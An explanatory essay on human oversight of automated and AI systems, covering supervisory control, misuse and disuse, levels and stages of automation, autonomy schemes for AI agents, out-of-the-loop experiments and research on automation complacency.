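# Levels of automation, misuse and disuse: can a person working closely with an AI still catch its errors?

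## What overseeing an automated system involves

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do all or part of a task that a person did or could do. Examples include an autopilot that holds an aircraft's altitude and an AI system that reads a scan or writes a program. Most such systems have an overseer, the person whose job includes noticing and correcting their errors. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have examined that job since the 1970s, at first mainly in cockpits and control rooms. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when its behaviour creates a risk.

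### From operator to supervisor

A worker who opens a steam valve by hand feels the result and adjusts. When a computer controls the valve, the worker tells it what temperature to hold, and it reads the sensors and moves the valve. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) placed this change in a short history of their field in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council. After the Second World War, designers concentrated on dials and levers, and later on person and machine as a single control loop. Computers then created a kind of work that, as the report acknowledges, the field hardly knew how to design for.

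Overseeing an automated system is called supervisory control. A person sets goals for the system, monitors it and steps in when needed. The term comes from an analogy with managing staff, who turn a manager's general directions into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense, the computer acts on new information by itself, through its own sensors and motors, with only blanket authorisation from the person. A looser sense also covers computers that only process data for display or translate a command into detailed steps. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to stop the doors from closing automatically. The amount the machine takes over varies widely, and researchers have ranked the possibilities on a scale of ten levels.

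The supervisor of any automated system works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. This step matters because a person can watch a fault unfold on a screen without understanding that it is a fault.

Nobody can follow every event in a complex system that acts partly by itself. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore wanted the computer to select the information a decision needs and to alert the supervisor to failures. This design is sensible, but it gives supervision a built-in weakness, because the supervisor sees the process largely through the machine being supervised.

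An overseer has to maintain situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. IEEE's overview *Situational Awareness* uses the engineer Mica Endsley's three-level model, in which each level depends on the one before. For example, an operator in a chemical plant reads the temperatures on a panel, infers that a cooling pump is failing, and foresees that the reactor will overheat unless someone acts. The operator could read every temperature correctly and still not realize that the pump is failing.

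People who never trained for a control room now do the same job. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools, with little human input. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone who sets an agent to work on a program is both its user and its overseer. That person wants the program finished, and is also supposed to judge each step the agent asks permission to take, using plans, commands and text that arrive faster than anyone can read them. Many keep approving steps but stop paying close attention to them, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

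### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

People can rely on automation too much or too little, and those who install it can make mistakes before anyone uses it. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave the field its terms for these errors: misuse, disuse and abuse.

*Use* means voluntarily switching automation on or off. A pilot uses the autopilot in this sense by engaging it for a long cruise and disengaging it to land by hand.

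*Misuse* is relying on automation more than its performance warrants. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground.

*Disuse* is ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. According to Parasuraman and Riley, the common cause of disuse is frequent false alarms.

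*Abuse* is the fault of designers and managers who automate whatever they can without regard for the people who remain, whose role becomes a by-product. It leads to both misuse and disuse. A bottling company, for example, might automate every step its engineers know how to automate and leave one worker in front of forty screens to deal with the rest. Nobody can watch forty screens, so the worker will probably either assume that all is well (misuse) or silence the alarms (disuse).

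*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) defines misuse as relying on an aid when ignoring it would have brought better results on balance, and disuse as ignoring an aid when relying on it would have. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. One bad outcome does not prove misuse. Someone who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100, and who could not have done better alone, will sometimes accept an error even though following the system was a good policy.

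A person who misses a problem because the machine did not flag it makes an omission error, and one who follows the machine's wrong advice makes a commission error. Dzindolet and colleagues open with an example of a commission error. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, in Colombia, typed part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight computer and accepted the first beacon on the list it returned. That beacon was at Bogotá, behind them, and the aircraft began turning towards it and flew into a mountain.

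In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a response. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted. Students followed those recommendations an average of 3.92 times, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right but the aid could be wrong.

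Yet the aided students did better overall, with about 89% of their responses correct, against 84% for the unaided students. The aid was right on the other 88 events, and it helped more on those than it hurt on the rest. A machine can therefore improve the joint result while making the person worse at catching the machine's failures. The exact rates will not carry over to airline crews, because the participants were undergraduates who were also doing a demanding joystick task.

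### The chain from error to correction

For an overseer to correct an error, several things have to happen in order. The overseer must look at the output in question, recognise that it is wrong, and then be willing and able to do something about it. The share of a system's errors that get this far is the catch rate:

catch rate = P(look) × P(recognise given look) × P(act given recognise)

Looking at a system's output means examining it closely enough to be able to notice an error. People can be busy with a system without doing this. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described long sessions of prompting, approving and asking for fixes, but they were hardly looking in this sense because they checked only whether the end result worked.

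Recognizing an error depends on the person's skill and on how visible the error is. Acting on it takes willingness, which includes trusting one's own judgement over the machine's, as well as time, authority and a control that has an effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, observe that a car that brakes by itself in an emergency leaves the driver no time to correct it. In a slower setting, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent a semester reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors wrote feedback every week, but it went into the model only once, and they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

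Because the terms multiply, the weakest one sets a ceiling. An overseer who looks at a fifth of the outputs cannot catch more than a fifth of the errors, however expert. (This holds for looking at random; a good hunch about where errors lie raises the chance that a wrong output gets a look.)

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong. Its overseer checks half of the decisions, recognises 60% of the errors among those, and acts on 90% of the errors recognised. A better system then replaces it and makes only 5 errors in 1,000 decisions, but because the overseer sees so few errors, they now check only 20% of the decisions.

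| | First system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in 1,000 | 20 | 5 |
| P(look) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| P(recognise given look) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| P(act given recognise) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Catch rate | 0.27 | 0.108 |
| Errors caught | 5.4 | 0.54 |
| Errors that slip through | 14.6 | 4.46 |

The overseer catches about 5 of the first system's 20 errors, but only about 0.5 of the better system's 5. The number of missed errors falls from 15 to 4.5, so if every error does the same harm, total harm falls by more than two thirds. That makes the better system the obvious choice, even though its overseer contributes almost nothing.

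This example assumes that the overseer checks less when the system is better, but there is a reason to expect that. The overseer finds one error for every 93 decisions checked with the first system and one for every 370 with the better one, so the same effort catches fewer errors. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models the same problem in paid work. If the AI errs with probability *p*, and a worker making effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*), the final output is wrong with probability *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). As *p* shrinks, the worker's effort makes less difference to that probability. An employer who pays only for accurate results must therefore offer larger and larger rewards to keep the worker checking, and the cost grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

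The example's assumption that recognition stays at 0.6 is generous. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers...* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition separately from whether people look, by requiring 801 untrained reviewers to judge every pair of photographs they were shown. Each pair showed two different people whom four commercial face recognition algorithms would have matched. Such software scores how alike two photographs are and declares a match above a chosen threshold, so a stricter threshold produces fewer false matches. The reviewers wrongly accepted about 8.5% of the false matches that only a loose threshold lets through, and 21% of those that also pass a much stricter one.

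The strict setting still results in far fewer false matches overall, because the software makes about a hundredth as many to begin with. But the false matches that remain are between strangers who really do look alike, and these are harder for people to spot too. The reviewers also failed to accept a third of the genuine matches. A catch rate does not measure how often an overseer wrongly overrules correct output.

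The fall in total harm in the worked example depends on all errors being equally bad. Suppose instead that one of the original 20 errors does 100 units of harm and the other 19 do one unit each. With the first system, 73% of errors slip through, for an expected harm of about 87 units. If the better system eliminates 15 of the small errors but keeps the large one, 89% slip through, and the expected harm is about 93 units. Far fewer errors get past the overseer, but the expected harm is slightly higher.

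That calculation assumes that the overseer is no more likely to catch a grave error than a trivial one. People do try to catch more of the grave ones. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked more carefully when they thought the stakes were higher. This is more difficult when the stakes are hard to see, as when a tenfold overdose appears in a long list of routine prescriptions and looks much like the lines around it.

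An increase in volume can also cancel the gain, and people tend to give cheap, accurate systems more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review agency whose applications triple because of AI-assisted development while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. In the worked example, the better system would let through as many errors as the old one once it made about 3,300 decisions for every 1,000 the old one made.

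### When the overseer thinks through the system

Many people who work with AI no longer judge its output from outside, as the overseers described so far do. They ask it what a document says and which options are worth considering, then judge its answer using ideas it supplied. A symbiotic system is a person and an AI coupled so closely that the AI helps form the person's beliefs and decisions. The hope for such a partnership goes back at least to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) describes human and AI as a single "coupled epistemic unit" whose safety has to come from the design of the pair.

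Baum and Laux suggest judging how far the coupling has gone by asking whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. A radiologist who reads both the mammogram and the AI's marks on it could have done so. But a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour only through an AI-generated overlay has no other view of them that would show an error in the overlay.

Close coupling with an AI could strengthen the chain or weaken it. Constant involvement might keep people looking, and an AI that explains its reasons and doubts might help them recognise errors they would have missed alone. But Baum and Laux hold that effective oversight needs judgement at least partly independent of the system, and that this kind of coupling erodes that independence. If they are right, the likely result is nominal oversight, in which a person formally approves the system's decisions or has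 the power to intervene, but could not in practice catch the errors that matter. In the worked example, the overseer of the better system corrects one decision in about 1,850, which is already close to nominal oversight without any coupling.

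## Levels and stages of automation, and what more automation costs

An overseer can stop a mistake before it does harm if the machine needs their approval to act, but can only repair the damage if they hear about the action afterwards. Researchers describe this difference in terms of levels of automation, meaning how much of a decision or action the machine takes over. They have also tried to measure what people lose as the level rises.

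### The ten levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT proposed ten levels of automation in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. This table paraphrases the usual wording of the levels, which comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | What the computer does | When the person can stop an error |
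|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Before choosing |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Before choosing |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Before choosing |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | When asked to approve |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | Until the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | After the action |
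| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | After the action, if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | After the action, if the computer reports it |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Never |

The biggest change comes between levels 6 and 7. Up to level 6, a wrong action goes ahead only if the person approves it or fails to veto it in time. From level 7 on, it has already happened by the time the person hears of it, which matters far more for a bank transfer than for a misspelt file name. A less obvious weakness of level 3 is that the person chooses freely among the remaining options but may never learn that the computer dropped the right one.

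### Four stages and the degree of automation

The ten levels mainly describe who chooses an action and who carries it out. A machine can also do the work that comes before the choice, so Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a monitor might pick up an abnormal heart rate, a program might use it with other symptoms to make a diagnosis and recommend a drug, and a pump might deliver the drug. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and leave the treatment to a doctor, or do the reverse.

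The degree of automation combines level and stage into one ranking. A higher level at the same stage counts as more automation, and so does a later stage at the same level. For example, if each stage is scored from 0 (manual) to 3 (fully automatic), a system that scores 3, 3, 0, 0 gathers and analyses information and leaves deciding and acting to a person. Adding a feature that recommends what to do might change the scores to 3, 3, 2, 0, which is a higher degree of automation.

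A system that scores 1, 1, 3, 0 does little analysis but makes the choice. Nobody can say whether it is more or less automated than one that scores 3, 3, 0, 0, because there is no agreed way to weigh analysis against choice. The degree of automation is ordinal, so it puts systems in order without measuring the distance between them, and it leaves some pairs unranked.

### Where current AI systems fall

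Three common kinds of AI system fit these scales reasonably well: a chat assistant that answers questions, a coding agent that asks before it runs each command, and the same agent with the permission requests switched off.

| Stage | Chat assistant | Coding agent that asks | Coding agent that does not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Partly or fully automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
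| Analysing it | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Choosing an action | Suggests one or a few (levels 3 and 4) | Proposes a command for approval (level 5) | Chooses by itself (level 7 or 8) |
| Carrying it out | The user does it | The agent, after approval | The agent |

The degree of automation rises from left to right. At levels 3 and 4, nothing happens until the user of a chat assistant acts, but by then the assistant has usually done most of the gathering and analysing. For example, a user who asks whether a contract allows early termination, and reads only the answer, makes the final choice without having read the contract.

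For agents, the level also depends on what counts as one decision. A coding agent might run fifty commands without asking and then submit the finished change for a colleague's approval. Each command is at level 7, while the change as a whole is at level 5. If one of the commands deletes a customer database, the approval comes too late. If the commands only edit a draft copy of the program, the approval comes in time, but the colleague has to find any mistake in the combined result of all fifty.

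### Level schemes for AI agents

Recent schemes for AI agents tend to have about five levels, and several define them by the role of the person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call the user an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer as the agent's autonomy increases. They take one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and describe how the same model with the same tools would handle it at each level:

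- Level 1 (operator): the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
- Level 2 (collaborator): the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
- Level 3 (consultant): the agent leads and asks for advice. The user can comment or pause the agent, but may have no way to edit its work directly.
- Level 4 (approver): the agent comes back only when it needs a password, hits an obstacle it cannot get past, or wants permission for a consequential action.
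- Level 5 (observer): the user can read a log of what the agent is doing and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues keep the model and tools the same because they regard autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action. An agent that asks before every command and one that asks only before risky commands are both at level 5 of the ten-level scale whenever they ask, but only the second fits Feng and colleagues' approver level. Asking selectively interrupts the user less, but something has to decide which commands are risky, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not do this reliably. They also leave open how to stop users from approving every request without checking it.

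They also give a reason to doubt that a higher level always means more risk. They argue that a level 4 agent that can earn money on its own once the user has clicked "approve" is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no click.

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level of autonomy by having it attempt a set of tasks alone, then adding human help in steps until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines the level. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability, since a more capable agent will need less help. The test also measures how well the agent performs with help, not how well the person helping would notice its mistakes.

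*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scheme with one that Morris and colleagues published in 2023, which names its levels after the AI's role, so "consultant" has nearly opposite meanings in the two schemes. At Morris and colleagues' level 2, "AI as a consultant," the AI contributes only when a person calls on it. At Feng and colleagues' level 3, the user is the consultant and the agent runs the project. A company that told a regulator it used AI "at the consultant level" could mean either.

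Other schemes build on these or on the original ten levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has five levels, numbered 0 to 4, and matches each to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. That rule makes sense if people find it harder to step in as the level rises, an idea human factors researchers have tested since the 1990s.

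### Out of the loop

A person is out of the loop when a machine has taken over direct control of a process and the person only watches or approves what it does. According to Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), that person can be slower to notice when something goes wrong, and may not know how to correct it or may have lost the manual skill to do so.

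In one of their examples, an engine on a Boeing 747 gradually failed over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated and kept the aircraft steady, so the pilots did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer cope, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the pilots recovered it. In another example, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the wing flaps and slats for take-off. They relied on an automatic system to warn them of such a mistake, and it failed.

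In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris looked for the cause. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on specialists' rules, and varied how much control people kept over the decisions. After the expert system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide. People lost less awareness when they kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. A person can accept a suggested route because it seems plausible, without comparing the alternatives as they would have to when planning it themselves.

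This result raised hopes that intermediate levels, at which person and machine share the work, would give most of the benefit of automation with few of its drawbacks. Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of their own, which assigned four jobs to the person, the computer or both: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. In some trials the automation stopped without warning for a minute at a time, and the student had to do everything. In others the experimenters froze the display and asked the student what was happening.

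Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped only to implement them. Sharing the job of generating options made them slower. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, also with thirty participants, found that automated implementation helped only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had relied on it to implement decisions recovered less well. Situation awareness was higher when the computer selected the option, contrary to what one would expect from the out-of-the-loop account. Recommending an "intermediate" level of automation is therefore too vague, because the results depended on which part of the work the computer took over.

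Automating one part of a job can also free attention for the others. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots flew a simulator in which a computer did none, some or all of a targeting task. The pilots always did the tracking and monitoring themselves, and their tracking was less accurate when they also had to do all the targeting.

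### Combining 18 experiments

Because the findings were so mixed, researchers tried pooling them. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that their group published in 2014. The lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, is the hypothesis that more automation improves results while the automation works and worsens them when it fails.

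The experiments used different tasks and measures, from the time taken to find a fault to the accuracy of a decision, so the analysts compared rankings. Within each experiment, manual work got rank 0 and the automated conditions got higher ranks as the degree of automation rose. The analysts then ranked the results, giving two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. A statistic called Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is

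τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

An experiment that compares manual work with two degrees of automation has three pairs of conditions. If performance is better with more automation in two pairs and worse in one, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A τ of 1 means that every step up in automation went with a better result, and −1 means the result was worse each time. The analysts averaged τ across the experiments that measured each outcome.

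| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.51 means that routine performance was better with more automation in about three pairs of conditions out of four. After a breakdown, performance was worse with more automation in about two pairs out of three. Tau gives only the direction of an effect, so these figures do not show whether recovery took a second longer or failed completely. The average for situation awareness also combines conflicting results. Five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

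The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. In those experiments, τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. For example, an operator whose display shows pressure falling in a pipe must still work out what to do, but one whose display reads "open valve 7" need not. The analysts suggest that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation, which helps when they have to take over. They advise keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever recovery from a breakdown is a serious concern, and they doubt that any medium degree of automation is without drawbacks.

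That advice is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The figure of −0.90 comes from those two, so it would be unwise to treat the boundary as a law.

A breakdown in these experiments also differs from most of the errors that overseers of AI need to catch. The automation stopped, and the participants had to do the task by hand. A chat assistant that invents a court case does not stop, so its user has to notice that something is wrong before taking over. The meta-analysis's measure of situation awareness is closer to this problem, because in some experiments it counted how often people missed a failure or followed wrong advice. The correlation for that measure was weaker and less consistent.

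### The dispute over expert crews

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), argued that results from simple tasks, which students can learn in a few hours, tell designers little about power stations or cockpits. They looked separately at the other four experiments, one of which tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. With more automation, routine performance was better in one experiment, worse in another and no different in two. None of the four found that more automation reduced situation awareness or made recovery worse.

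Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures with a computerised aid that did none, some or most of the work. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on performance during failures. The lumberjack hypothesis implied that more automation would reduce workload and awareness and make performance worse when something failed.

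Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed while the aid kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults and does not itself fail might well improve their performance. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. With only eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real difference.

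They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings mattered most at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

The operators' own ratings are harder to fit with Jamieson and Skraaning's conclusion. In their slides for a talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they show that crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as the procedures became more automated, a result they mark as support for the lumberjack hypothesis. Wickens and colleagues complain that the published article gave this result too little weight.

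The most important objection, for catching a machine's errors, is that the valve failed while the aid kept working. The experiment suggests that expert crews with a working aid can handle a broken valve at least as well as crews without one, but it doesn't show what they would do if the aid told them to skip a step. The small number of crews is a weaker objection to the result on situation awareness, because a small sample can easily hide a loss but is a poor explanation for a gain. That result also depends on whether knowing what matters counts as awareness. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is still an open question in complex workplaces, which seems right.

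In a more recent experiment, the automation itself did fail. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 non-pilots identify ships in a flight simulator while an automated pilot flew the aircraft. In one version, the autopilot followed a fixed search pattern and the participant had to steer it away from armed ships. In the other, it avoided them by itself, which greatly reduced damage to the aircraft when there were many ships on the screen. But occasionally the avoidance program could not find a safe path and flew into danger without warning, and the aircraft took damage unless the participant intervened.

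Under the heavy workload, 70.3% of participants answered a question about the situation correctly when they did the avoiding themselves, against 44.4% when the autopilot did it. The gap may not reflect a loss of awareness, because the questions were different. Participants who did the avoiding themselves were asked for the number of red targets, and an answer within one counted as correct. With the autopilot, they were asked which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships, which may have been harder. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control station just as much with either version, so if awareness did fall, it wasn't because they looked at the station less.

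### Can automation and human control both be high?

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) argues that more automation need not mean less human control, and puts the two on separate axes. A single scale from manual to automatic makes each step towards the machine look like a loss of control for the person. A surgical robot can be high on both axes, because it makes finer cuts than a hand could while the surgeon decides where to cut. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, since nobody could react in time. Playing the piano is low on automation and high on control.

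Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX let its flight-control software act on data from a single sensor, left the software out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. But people with full control can make deadly mistakes that a simple device would prevent. Many aircraft, for instance, have a lock that stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the wheels are on the ground.

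Shneiderman is right that a designer can add automation without removing the person's power to decide. But the four stages already describe the surgical robot quite well, since the surgeon chooses the action and the machine helps carry it out. The two-axis picture works better as a correction to the ten levels than to the fuller model of levels and stages.

Being able to intervene is also only part of catching an error. The user of a coding agent may be able to pause it, edit its work and undo every change, which would put the agent high on both axes, but these controls don't help if the user hasn't noticed the mistake. A surgeon at least watches the cut being made. Drawing human control as a separate axis doesn't show whether a given kind of automation makes people less aware, which has to be tested by experiment.

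### What a level can predict

A system's level of automation sets the last moment at which a person can prevent harm. Knowing the level helps in deciding, for example, whether an agent should be able to delete files without asking. The stage of automation also matters, because people may find it harder to take over once a machine has been choosing actions for them.

Practitioners have had trouble describing automation with a single number. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six realistic nuclear scenarios by level of automation, using counts and durations of automatic activity, and found that they could produce almost any ranking by changing the formula. They also cite a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written strict hierarchies of levels into their policies. Several dropped them because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight-management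 computer on and off in combinations that can't be ranked in a single order. The car industry's standard levels of driving automation leave out automatic emergency braking.

The level of automation does not determine what share of errors people catch. Complacency experiments have found that whether people check a machine's work depends on how reliable it has been. It also depends on how many decisions the machine sends them. When people do check, their ability to recognise an error depends partly on what the display shows, which transparency experiments have varied.

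Suppose a level 5 coding agent asks for approval 200 times a day. Its overseer reads 5% of the requests closely, recognises 60% of the errors in those requests and acts on 90% of the errors recognised. The catch rate is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.027. Another agent works at level 7 on a draft copy of the program, and its overseer reviews the day's changes together in the evening. This overseer reads 80% of the changes closely, recognises only half of the errors in them because errors are harder to find in a long set of changes, and again acts on 90%. The catch rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, more than thirteen times as high despite the higher level of automation. If the level 7 agent worked on the live program instead, the overseer would find the same errors, but they might already have affected customers.

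## Why people stop checking reliable systems

People who work with a machine that is usually right tend to check its output less over time. Researchers call this automation complacency when people check less often than they should and so miss the machine's failures. Experimenters can count missed failures fairly easily, but showing that people should have been checking is harder, because checking takes time and attention that they could spend on something else.

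### The engine monitor experiments

Investigators had blamed accidents on complacency for years before anyone showed its effects in the laboratory. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) did so in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, using 40 people and a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment's four 30-minute sessions, participants had to keep a moving target centred by hand, manage the fuel supply, and watch over an automated engine monitor, all at the same time. The monitor detected most engine malfunctions, and participants were supposed to notice and respond to any it missed.

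The experimenters varied the monitor's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. It stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. Participants whose monitor had constant reliability noticed 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose monitor varied noticed 82%. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When people had only the engine monitor to watch, they noticed nearly every failure, whether its reliability was constant or varying.

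The experiment is better evidence that people stop checking predictable automation than that they stop checking accurate automation, because some of the participants with a constant monitor had a consistently poor one. A constant monitor's behaviour never changed, so nothing prompted participants to revise their first impression of it.

The monitor also failed many times per session, whereas a real autopilot or alarm may fail once in years. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. About half of the participants with several tasks noticed, and they were more likely to do so if the failure came in the first ten minutes rather than the last ten. The same decline appeared among people who had only a very simple monitoring task, but not among those who had only a more complex one. People therefore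 seem to stop paying attention to a dull enough display even when they have no other work.

Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had looked for complacency in an earlier experiment and found little. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, 40 students watched 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. They had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half the students had an aid that announced such pairs, but the experimenters programmed it to miss two, one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

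The 20 aided students caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed, and the unaided students caught 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to stop searching for themselves. Both groups also had to report any aircraft whose altitude reading changed to three Xs, which the aid never announced. They were equally quick at this throughout, so the aided students were apparently still scanning the screen.

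Students with the aid took 28 seconds on average to notice the first conflict it missed, twice as long as students without it. On the second conflict, the averages were 26 seconds with the aid and 24 without, mainly because the unaided students had become slower. A 14-second delay could matter to a real controller, but it is a much smaller effect than missing two failures out of three.

### Where the attention goes

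The students at the radar screen probably did so well because they had no other task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

In the engine experiment, participants who neglected the tracking task saw the target drift away almost at once, but neglecting the gauges usually had no visible effect because the monitor was handling them. Participants therefore shifted their attention to tracking, where it made an obvious difference. Each time they skipped a glance at the gauges without harm, the next glance seemed less necessary, until the monitor missed a malfunction while they were busy with the target. On this account, a complacent person can be working hard the whole time and still miss the failure, because the effort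 is going into another task.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. That is unsurprising if people practice with a system that seldom fails, since they mostly watch it work. Parasuraman and Manzey also argue that attention plays a large part in automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's recommendation too much weight, although people sometimes accept wrong advice even after looking at it.

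On this account, someone who starts a coding agent and then answers email is in much the same position as the participants with three tasks. Someone who watches the agent work is closer to the students at the radar screen and should catch more errors. But few people will want to watch, because they delegate work to free themselves for something else.

### The objection that complacency explains nothing

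Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that complacency is a folk label, an everyday word that sounds like an explanation but isn't one. Suppose an investigator writes that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent. If the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, the investigator has described the accident again without explaining it. The label also blames the crew's character, and may distract from a badly placed display or an excessive workload.

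Parasuraman and others replied that researchers can define and measure such concepts well enough to make testable predictions. The engine experiment supports them. The experimenters changed only how steady the monitor was, and detection rose from 33% to 82%. An eye tracker can also count how often someone looks at a gauge, whether or not they miss anything. The objection is much stronger against accident reports, because investigators often know what the crew missed but have no record of where the crew was looking.

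Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missed failures alone do not show that people are complacent. A person with several things to watch should look most often at those that change frequently or where a miss would have serious consequences. Even someone who follows the best possible strategy will miss an occasional failure that happens while they are rightly looking elsewhere. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out the best rate of checking and then show that people checked less often than that.

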